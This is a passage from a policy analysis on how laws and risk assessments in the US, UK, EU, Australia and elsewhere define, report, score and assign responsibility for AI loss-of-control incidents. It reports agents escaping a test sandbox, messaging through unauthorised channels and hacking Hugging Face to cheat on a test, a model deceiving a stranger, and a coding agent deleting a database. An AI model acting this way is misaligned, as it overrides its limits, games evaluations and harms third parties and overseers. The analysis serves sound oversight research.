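The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined reportable incidents more broadly. A developer would have had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

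Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The main remaining difference is how quickly developers must report an incident, which Hochul announced would be within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. She also announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect in January 2027.

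Companies can deal with two states more easily when their definitions are similar. But the agreement also meant that New York lost its wider trigger, which would have covered many more near misses.

A federal law could have overridden both states' laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier congressional draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked for three years any state laws aimed specifically at AI model development.

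### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the broadest definition of the group. Stix and colleagues quote it in full. An AI system is out of control if it does any of the following:

- acts against its instructions or programming
- departs from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- goes beyond the scope they intended
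- pursues goals other than the ones they intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

The definition doesn't make clear whether its last few words apply to all seven items or only to the final one, which one more clause could have settled. If they apply only to the final item, a customer service chatbot that grants a refund against company policy would count as having escaped control. Applying them to the whole list would make the definition extremely narrow, because hardly any single failure harms humanity. The word "otherwise" somewhat supports this narrow reading, since it suggests that the earlier items are also examples of harmful behaviour.

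A broad definition is easier to defend here because the senators use it mainly to decide what the government should test. Testing for too many kinds of failure wastes some time, but companies would have more reason to object if they had to report them all. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days from the bill's enactment to start evaluating how likely "adverse AI incidents" are. These include loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and weaponisation by foreign adversaries. The tests would cover systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, the department would then use the results to propose permanent rules, which could include certification and licensing.

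The table applies three of the texts to four cases. The answers are inferences from the wording, and no court or regulator has ruled on them.

| Case | EU: must the developer report it? | California: must the developer report it? | Hawley–Blumenthal, read literally: is it loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent wipes a company's database against instructions, and staff restore it | Probably not | No | Yes |
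| Mythos 5 attacks a software project in AISI's July 2026 test, and no harm results | Probably not | No | Yes |
| A model exploits a security flaw to copy itself to a foreign server, and hurts nobody | Probably, within five days for Code signatories | Probably not, unless it deceived its developer | Yes |
| An agent shuts down a hospital's network against instructions, and a patient dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

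In the second case, Mythos 5 deceived a stranger, not its developer, so even California's fourth item does not apply. The third case is the most troubling. Getting the copy back might be extremely costly or impossible, so the case could well meet the strict 2026 international definition, yet a Californian developer would probably have no duty to report it.

### Three proposals in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

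| Bill | Sponsors | Who would check models | What developers would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | To meet government safety standards before internal or external deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

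The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the July version, whose lead sponsor was Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Its duties varied with the size of the developer and included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of "catastrophic risk", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This wording is close to California's. Obernolte's name is not on the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

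Under the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills, the duty would begin much earlier than in California. A developer would have to satisfy someone that a model was safe before using or releasing it, so the regulator would not have to wait for an injury. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval requirement as applying to release, while the SAFE AI Act also covers internal deployment. This difference could matter a great deal for loss of control, because a model might escape while its developer was still using it privately, before applying for approval to release it.

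*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, but did not define loss of control. Two parts of the later draft would need something like a definition. One makes developers liable for "unintended actions" that their models take against third parties. Courts would have to decide whose intention counts when the developer, the business running the agent and the user wanted different things. The other lets the regulator require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

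Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, apart from an emergency power to halt a model. Its sponsors were still asking experts for comments in November, so the wording may change.

### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), and no company gained or lost a duty because of it.

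The order does make official documents easier to misread. Someone who knows how researchers use the term might assume that the federal guidance on an "SI control incident" concerns a distant future. Foreign officials comparing American texts with their own face the same trap. (No public source records anyone making this mistake.)

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Governments outside the United States and China mostly have to regulate models that companies in those two countries built. Schwab and colleagues studied the rules in twenty such jurisdictions, which they call "AI middle-powers". The sample includes the EU, Britain, Australia, Japan, Brazil and Kenya.

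Five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using the same search terms. They read the original texts, not summaries, and sorted the relevant provisions into four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and monitoring, and incident reporting. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a finding. Experts on each jurisdiction then checked the findings. The team left out defence and national security, where many rules are secret.

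The researchers made a special effort to find provisions on loss of control. They counted any rule, including those in general AI laws, about systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist oversight, or that recursively improve themselves. They still found loss of control in only 11 risk assessment provisions, compared with 21 each for fundamental rights and cyber risks. Five of the 11 were EU provisions that apply before a model's release, and four assigned the assessment to a public authority.

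Loss of control also appears in prohibitions, but each jurisdiction that the researchers describe approaches it differently:

- Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- The Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and for real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions.
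- The EU's Code tells developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

At least four of the twenty jurisdictions have some provision on loss of control, but no two of these four use the same threshold or trigger. New South Wales has gone furthest in developing a test for loss of control. Its government agencies must use an assessment framework to check whether a system can be shut down without resistance, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation.

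Very little of this binds developers. Only 22% of the provisions identified were in binding law. Outside the EU, no developer had a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents. Britain has 12 binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. South Korea has written binding duties for developers, but its framework act doesn't mention loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. Its threshold for training compute is ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two conditions, one on whether it is state of the art and one on severity. The EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, but the model would fall outside South Korea's special class.

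Many of the other jurisdictions rely on existing regulators, such as financial supervisors. This is quick because the regulators already have powers over the firms and a working channel for reports. But the old triggers for firms' duties still apply, so an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment might not create any duty, however serious it was.

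The study's results probably favor the EU slightly, because its categories come partly from the AI Act. The twenty jurisdictions were also chosen deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole.

### Why legislators prefer narrow definitions

If a government can fine a company for breaking a rule, the rule must be clear enough for the company to follow. American courts can strike down a penal law that is too vague to give fair warning. Obernolte made the same point when he promised developers "clear rules of the road".

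California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it, how complicated that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold of 10^26 operations does reasonably well on all three criteria, but a phrase such as "beyond the scope intended" would do badly because the intention may be known only to an engineer.

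Broad definitions might also produce more reports than the regulator can review. AI agents carry out enormous numbers of tasks and often misread instructions. If every deviation were reportable, cautious companies would report them all, and an official looking for the one case of deliberate concealment would have to find it among thousands of spreadsheet errors.

Precision can also make the law stricter, because a vague duty may be almost impossible to enforce even if it sounds demanding. Schwab and colleagues point out that a company can't miss a deadline if the rule doesn't set one. Of the 27 reporting provisions in their study, only three specified both a period for reporting and a consequence for failing to report.

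The drawback is that the authorities may learn about a failure only after someone has been hurt. This criticism applies best to California's incident reports, since three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm. It is less fair to the law as a whole, because developers must also assess catastrophic risks in advance and submit summaries of internal risks. But those documents describe what the company expects to happen. A near miss is often the first evidence that the company was wrong, and California generally doesn't require developers to report one.

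Gomez and colleagues compared California's law with the EU's and found gaps in both (summarised by Schwab and colleagues). Neither law requires developers to report near misses, provides a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count, or lets anyone escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The last gap is especially serious for loss of control, because the first event large enough to meet the threshold could be irreversible.

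Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles and called it a "foundational but limited" regime. It asks whether a law based on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. Campaigners have gone further since the incidents of summer 2026. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent evaluations before any internal or external deployment.

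The argument sharpened in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the bill would have applied only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The bill's thresholds are nearly the same as California's. They are more reasonable for deciding when a developer must start planning than for deciding when the government can act, because officials would have to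 show that a disaster on that scale was likely while the company held most of the evidence.

Certainty matters mainly when a developer can be punished, so it matters much less for a confidential report that can't lead to a fine. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database for such reports, with no threat of penalty for those who file them. An Indian committee on AI in finance likewise recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage companies to report quickly. Both are still proposals, and a company with something to hide could ignore a voluntary database.

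## Sudden event or slow change: how the risk is scored

A developer can report an incident only if one has happened, and some forms of loss of control may never produce one. The House of Lords Library describes several ways people could lose control gradually. They could trust automated decisions too much (automation bias), the decisions could become too fast or complex for anyone to check, or companies could automate more than they can oversee because their competitors are doing the same. These changes have no specific date, unlike a model copying itself to a foreign server, which happens at a particular time even if nobody notices until later.

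Whether a risk is defined as an event or a condition determines how a national threat assessment can score it. For an event, an assessor can ask how likely it is in the next five years and how much harm it would do. Those questions barely make sense for a condition that is already developing, so the assessor has to ask how far the change has gone and how hard it would be to reverse. For example, if AI systems make a third of a country's lending decisions, that figure measures how far the change has gone, not the chance that the country will lose control of its banks.

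Even a sudden event can be hard to date. Suppose a developer trains a misaligned model this year, the model copies itself out of the company next year, and it brings down a power grid two years after that. An assessor who dates the catastrophe to the escape will give a higher probability of one in the next two years than an assessor who dates it to the blackout, even if they agree about everything else.

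British planners plot acute risks on a grid of likelihood against impact. The UK government says standard scales let emergency planners and businesses compare threats and set priorities. It also uses likelihood and impact to choose which risks to list as the country's most significant, so it is unclear how a risk without a score could be included.

The UK government recommends workshops for assessing chronic risks. Participants pick several risks, write short scenarios in which they combine, and trace the consequences for up to 20 years. In one exercise, "nothing is rejected as too improbable", whereas the method for acute risks excludes highly unlikely extremes. The chronic method therefore arguably leaves more room to consider loss of control. But workshops produce scenarios and possible remedies, which can't be ranked against an acute risk such as a flood. The government also assesses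 chronic risks less often than acute ones. Ministers plan to publish the next analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

### One estimate, four scores

To see how much the label matters, suppose experts put the chance of a particular loss-of-control incident at 8% over five years (an invented figure). If the risk stays constant, the chance of getting through any one year without an incident is the fifth root of 0.92, or about 0.983, so the chance of an incident in a given year is about 1.7%. Over two years, it is 1 − 0.92^(2/5), or about 3.3%.

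| How planners classify the incident | Period | Chance of an incident | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, at a constant rate | Five years | 8% | 5–25% |
| Malicious risk, at a constant rate | Two years | 3.3% | 1–5% |
| Malicious risk, at a rate that doubles every year | Two years | 0.8% | 0.2–1% |
| Chronic risk | None | No estimate | No place on the grid |

The calculation assumes that planners can learn nothing about the next year from a year without an incident. It also assumes that every row refers to the same incident with the same threshold of harm, with only the classification and trend differing between rows.

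The third row does not assume a constant rate, since that assumption is doubtful for a technology that is improving quickly. If the rate doubles every year, the risk over the five years is split in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which add up to 31. The first two years account for only 3 of the 31 parts, so the chance of an incident in that time is 1 − 0.92^(3/31), or about 0.8%. Planners chose the two-year period for fast-changing threats, but here it would give a fast-growing risk a low score while there was still plenty of time to prepare. If planners repeated the calculation three years later and no incident had occurred, they would get 6.3%, which is two bands higher.

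Classifying a risk as malicious rather than accidental does not always change its likelihood band. If the event is equally likely each year, a five-year chance between 5% and about 12% drops a band when planners assess it over two years, but a chance between about 12% and 25% stays in the same band. Planners leave the risk off the grid if they classify it as chronic, whatever the estimate.

Officials would also have trouble deciding whether the incident was malicious. In the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, they defined a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". The head of MI5 has called AI an actor, but he also said in 2025 that it "may never 'mean' us harm". If he is right about that, loss of control is not malicious by this definition, and planners should use the five-year period. Oddly, a system that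 means no harm would then get a higher score than one that does. With a catastrophic impact, the 8% estimate would put it in the same square of the grid as a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. (No official has published such a score.)

### The Australian stress test

In August 2025, the campaigning charity Good Ancestors tried the British method on AI in Australia, which had no national risk assessment. In its AI Legislation Stress Test, 64 experts assessed five threats. *Horizon 2* (2025), the charity's submission to the Australian government, gives the definitions and results.

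The experts judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it occurred. Moderate harm meant roughly nine deaths or A$20 million in economic costs. The percentages below are shares of the experts.

| Threat | Definition | Current measures are inadequate | At least a 55% chance of moderate harm | "Significant" harm or worse if it occurs |
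|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An agent incompetently pursues the goal its user intended | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent competently pursues a goal its user did not intend | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | People remove the safety features of a model that anyone can download | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model gives people specialist knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon | 84% | 33% | 77% |
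| Loss of control | An AI system escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself | 93% | 18% | 74% |

Fewer experts called loss of control likely than any other threat, but 54% of the experts expected it to be catastrophic if it happened, with over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) puts the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20% over five years and rates it as comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence on the British scale.

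These results depend heavily on the definitions. Good Ancestors' example of an unreliable agent is a coding agent that deleted a company's database in July 2025. This is apparently the same incident that Apollo Research thought arguably met the European definition of loss of control. An official using the European wording would probably count unauthorised agent actions as loss of control too, since the user can no longer reliably direct the agent. For that threat, 47% of the experts thought moderate harm was likely, compared with 18% for loss of control as the test defined it. The same experts could therefore support very different scores for "loss of control". (This is an inference from the definitions and results.)

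The comparison with a pandemic is also shaky. British planners estimate the likelihood and impact of a single scenario, so the 5–25% band for a pandemic refers to an outbreak in which half the population falls ill. The Australian team asked how likely a threat was to cause at least moderate harm, and then how bad the harm might be, so its 10–20% includes incidents with ten deaths. If about half of these incidents were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe would be 5–10%, which is still within the pandemic's band. This estimate is rough because the one-half is based on the 54% of experts who expected a catastrophe, which is not the same as a 54% chance of one.

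The Australian team also gave different names to several levels of its impact scale, although it used almost the same ranges of deaths as British planners. It called 9 to 40 deaths "moderate", while British planners call that range "limited" and use "moderate" for 41 to 200. A British official who read that experts expected "moderate" harm would picture something several times worse than they meant.

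The team also did not clearly separate sudden events from ongoing conditions. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release for the test, describes the harm from dangerous capabilities as 200 to 1,000 deaths *per year*. An annual toll suits a continuing problem such as road accidents, but it is harder to combine with the chance that something happens at least once in five years.

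The release presents the test as an answer to the government's call for an analysis of gaps in regulation, but names no outside body that commissioned the work. It says the experts came from leading universities, law firms and AI labs, but not how the team chose them. The selection matters because people who agree to assess AI threats may be more worried than their colleagues, and Good Ancestors was campaigning for an Australian AI law and a national AI safety institute. Australia has since set up the institute, so the experts' verdict on government measures is partly out of date. Only 64 experts took part, so the 18% who thought harm from loss of control was likely were about a dozen people.

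The test still shows that experts will give numerical estimates for loss of control when asked, and that they distinguish it from other AI risks. They judged it less likely than the other four threats but more often catastrophic, a difference that a single entry for "AI" would hide.

### American assessments without likelihoods

Almost none of the American agencies that assessed AI risks in 2024 estimated how likely those risks were. An executive order of October 2023 gave nine agencies 90 days to assess AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and food supplies. They produced 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the assessments against six basic steps and published the results in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*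 (2024).

The agencies described AI better than they measured its risks. All 17 assessments identified how the sector used or might use AI, and 16 identified ways to reduce the risks. Only one estimated how likely any of the risks were, and none measured the level of risk, which requires estimates of both likelihood and impact.

In ten assessments, the agencies did not link their remedies to particular risks, and in the other seven they did so only partly. The GAO thought this was partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. For example, one agency suggested backup systems and kill switches for compromised AI systems. A water company would want to know how likely a compromise was before deciding whether to pay for a kill switch or a better firewall.

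The agencies blamed the short deadline, how quickly uses of AI were changing, and a lack of data. Officials at CISA, which coordinated the work, said historical data might remain limited because the technology was new. But the Department of Homeland Security's template had not asked for likelihoods, so the results are weak evidence that nobody could have estimated them, especially since one agency did.

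Better numbers might still have revealed little about loss of control. The department's guidance sorted AI risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. A misaligned agent would presumably come under the last of these, along with ordinary software bugs, so even a complete assessment might have had no separate figure for it. (This is an inference from the categories.)

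The department agreed to improve its guidance and originally expected to finish by March 2025. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, with a new target of March 2027, according to the GAO. The department said that a wider review of infrastructure policy, following another executive order, had paused the work. If the department meets the new date, it will finish the guidance more than three years after the first assessments.

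### The missing half of the register

In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, complained that the 2023 register left AI out of the acute risks. Suzanne Raine, a former head of the government's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, had made a broader criticism of the 2020 edition in *Half of the National Risk Register is Missing* (2021), an article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. She did not discuss AI.

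Raine thought the register covered only half of the risks. It listed bad things that could happen to Britain, but not what could stop the country from achieving its own goals. For a government that hoped to make Britain a global technology hub, she suggested entries such as the break-up of the United Kingdom and "not inventing the right things".

Loss of control could belong in both halves. An incident that injured nobody could still set back the government's plans for AI adoption by years if it frightened customers away. The present register would probably leave it out because the direct harm was too small, while a register of risks to national goals would have a reason to include it. (This applies Raine's argument to a case she did not consider.)

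Raine also warned against assuming that ranking threats by likelihood puts officials on the way to managing them. The previous register correctly identified a pandemic as the most significant risk, yet the country was still poorly prepared for COVID-19. Each department decided for itself when a risk was serious enough to act on, and some departments had more influence at the centre of government than others. This matters for campaigners who want AI risks on the grid, because a high score would not by itself produce a plan.

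Her remedy was to have analysts follow risks continuously and raise the alarm when one changed. "If you wait for evidence you will fail to anticipate", she wrote. A central team in the Cabinet Office would combine the analysts' judgements, with help from specialist centres like the one she had run. MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre resembles one of these.

### The case against scoring too early

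Planners have not publicly answered Raine's argument as it applies to AI, but the UK government's reasons for not scoring chronic risks suggest a reply. When a technology is changing quickly, a score could mislead people more than no score would. An 8% chance based on a questionnaire would sit in the same square of the grid as an 8% chance based on a century of river measurements. A local council would have no reason to treat them differently, and might take money from flood defences to prepare for something far less certain.

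The Government Office for Science prefers to explore several futures. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates scenarios first developed in 2023, says that the way AI will transform society "remains highly uncertain".

The largest recent survey of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives planners some support. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They worked anonymously, read one another's reasons and could change their ratings. They also spread their probabilities across five levels of harm. Tying each probability to a particular level avoids the mismatch in the Australian test. Assuming governments and companies took no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths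 or more than $100 billion in losses.

These numbers are hard to use in a national assessment. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at exactly 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 89%. In fact the risks overlap, so nobody can simply combine them. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities. That category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures together, so a British planner could not tell whether to use the two-year or the five-year period. (The 89% calculation and the comparison with British practice are inferences, not findings of the survey.)

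Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Small changes in how they defined the levels of harm could have moved a risk across the 10% line. Their survey is not fully independent of the Australian test, because Alexander Saeri contributed to the test and Greg Sadler, the test's lead author, co-wrote the survey.

This is a good argument against publishing a precise figure, but a weaker one against publishing any estimate. Planners could spread loss of control across several bands, as they did with digital resilience failure, and state that the estimate rests on expert opinion. Leaving the risk off the grid can also mislead people, because a hospital manager who sees no entry may conclude that officials consider it negligible.

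The planners' case is stronger for gradual loss of control. If people slowly lose the ability to run a service without AI, there may be no single event whose probability anyone could estimate. It would be more useful for an assessor to track, from year to year, how many important decisions AI systems make and how long staff would need to take over if someone switched the systems off.

The same measurements could also improve the score for a sudden incident. Each new AI agent with access to a power grid adds another chance of an incident, and the harm is likely to be worse if engineers have forgotten how to run the grid without AI. In the worked example, growing dependence on AI could be one reason the rate rises.

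## Accident, attack or neither: who takes charge

When an AI system breaks into a company's network, officials have to decide what kind of event it is, because that largely determines whom they call. It is an attack if a hostile state sent the system, and an accident if the system damaged something by mistake during ordinary work. If the system broke in deliberately but nobody sent it, the event is neither, or possibly both. Governments faced this case in July 2026.

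### How a label selects a lead department

Britain names a lead department for each risk in advance so that ministers don't have to pick one during an emergency. The choice usually depends on the cause of the harm or the sector it affects. For example, the health department leads on pandemics and the Home Office on terrorism.

The cause can change who is in charge even when the damage is the same. If a faulty valve causes an explosion at a chemical works, engineers and safety inspectors handle most of the response. If a bomb causes it, counter-terrorism police treat the site as a crime scene and the engineers may have to wait outside.

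An AI incident would pose the same problem within hours. People who think they have had an accident tend to repair the fault, restart the system and warn others who use it. People who think they are under attack tend to keep quiet, preserve evidence and look for the culprit. Either response could go wrong if an AI agent had acted on its own. A quick restart would leave the cause in place, while secrecy would delay a warning to other organisations running the same model. (This is an inference from how the two kinds of response usually work.)

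Loss of control apparently has no entry in the public National Risk Register, so there is no published scenario for a lead department to take responsibility for. Ministers could appoint a department once an incident began, but unless the classified assessment covers the risk, that department would probably have to use a plan written for something else, most likely a cyber attack.

### The Hugging Face incident

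OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) gives the developer's account. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The tests ran without many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got online anyway and exchanged messages through unauthorised channels. They also broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test, although nobody had told them to attack it.

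About 1,200 of the agents found their shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some of the others wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and left. Most of the agents already had the right answers from an easier form of cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would reject those answers.

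For several days, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, said "an autonomous AI agent system" had driven the intrusion from start to finish. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July. Hugging Face had reported the hack to the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters.

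The safety filters on other AI models made a similar mistake about who was attacking whom. According to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*, Hugging Face's engineers were blocked when they tried to analyse the intrusion with leading American models, because the filters couldn't tell an incident responder from an attacker. The engineers used a Chinese model on their own servers instead.

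OpenAI's description changed as well. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later it called the same event a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make "loss-of-control incidents" possible. The first description suggests calling a cyber security agency, and the second suggests also calling people who understand why the model acted as it did.

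### Five ways to classify one event

The table shows how each kind of public body would probably classify the incident under its own definition. These are inferences from the definitions, and most of the bodies have not published a formal classification.

| Kind of body | Probable classification | What its officials would check first |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministries and AI institutes | Misbehaviour by a model | The agents' logs and reasoning |
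| Emergency planners | A cyber incident too small for the national register | Whether any essential service had stopped |
| Intelligence and cyber agencies | An attack, until they could rule out a human sponsor | Who sent the agents |
| Defence ministries | A civilian failure outside the chain of command | Whether military networks ran the same models |
| Regulators | A reportable incident, if it met the legal trigger | Whether anyone had been hurt |

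Intelligence agencies usually define a threat by capability and intent, so they most needed to know whether a person had directed the agents. OpenAI answered that from its own records in about a week. If OpenAI had been slower or less open, investigators might have spent much longer looking for a hacker who didn't exist.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had written in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that this was arguably so. The only kind of reportable incident that might have applied involves a model deceiving its developer, and the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to report an incident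 only after classifying it, while officials often need the report to classify it.

Under the joint guidance that American agencies issued in October, the event would count as both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. This is also an inference. An automated label on the OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) likewise describes a malfunction that led directly to a cyberattack, though the monitor's labels are not the OECD's official view. Classing an event as both does not settle which team is in charge.

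### What governments called it and did

In Washington, several parts of government took an interest at once. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. His office advises on policy and does not run emergency responses. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on models "autonomously attacking" Hugging Face, and complained that the company had seemingly failed to notice in real time. According to a news report on the website of Lieu's office, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would require the Commerce Department to accredit auditors of AI companies and would create a post to oversee AI security.

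Including the FBI, the choices for who takes charge are a science adviser, a police agency, a homeland security committee and a commerce department. Each is defensible, but each fits a different idea of what happened.

Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI, gave the first official reaction in Britain, saying the breach carried "material national security risks", Information Matters reported. On 4 August, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a statement about "unsanctioned actions" and "human-like deceptive behaviour" by AI models but did not discuss individual cases, according to UK Defence Journal. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wanted real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected, because detecting an incident afterwards would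 not be enough.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used the same word, "unsanctioned", for the agents that attacked outsiders during its own test that July. It also wrote that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority in a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public models. Like the American test of whether anyone instructed an agent, the word lets officials avoid choosing between accident and attack but doesn't establish who should respond.

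AISI responded through cyber channels. It declared a security incident, and its security team led the response for the first hour. AISI then brought in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, the NCSC, GitHub, the models' developers and its American counterpart, according to an account posted on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Those were sensible choices for malicious code on a public website, but AISI would need to bring in different bodies if an agent manipulated a market or made false emergency calls.

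Singapore also treated the problem as network security. In an advisory responding to the Hugging Face incident, its technology regulator, IMDA, told organisations to assess their risks and limit what an intruder could reach.

In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026), Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, pointed out that people had chosen to lower the models' safety limits, designed the test environment and given the agents the tool that let them reach the internet. She rejected the idea that the incident simply happened to OpenAI. On this view it was a preventable security failure, and a regulator or a court should take charge of what follows. Her argument about blame is persuasive, and OpenAI partly accepts the blame, but the argument is less help to an official in the first hour, who has to stop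 the agents whoever is at fault.

### Responsibility in Britain before and after July

Britain's arrangements were unclear before the incident. On 5 March 2026, Narayan answered a question about preparedness for loss of control without naming a coordinating body, though he said the government would legislate on AI where evidence showed serious gaps. He probably understated what existed, because the science ministry had a risk unit that coordinated work with AISI, the ministry's own institute. That was still far short of a plan for the whole government.

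Then the ministry itself disappeared. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the hack, the government published *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet on how the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was reorganising Whitehall. It divided up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as follows:

- AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office.
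- Science went to an enlarged business department.
- Telecoms, online safety and the government's digital service went to the culture department.

Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to drive overall AI strategy. AISI discovered its own agents' misbehaviour six days after the fact sheet came out.

The fact sheet does not say what happened to the science ministry's AI risk register. That register mattered because it was the one that included loss-of-control scenarios, as Jarvis had told Parliament in February. The Cabinet Office most likely holds it now, since it took over AI strategy and AISI, but the government has not publicly named the holder. If so, one department now has the national register, the AI register, the emergency planners and the model testers. Officials could then no longer explain the difference between the two registers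 by saying that they belong to different ministries.

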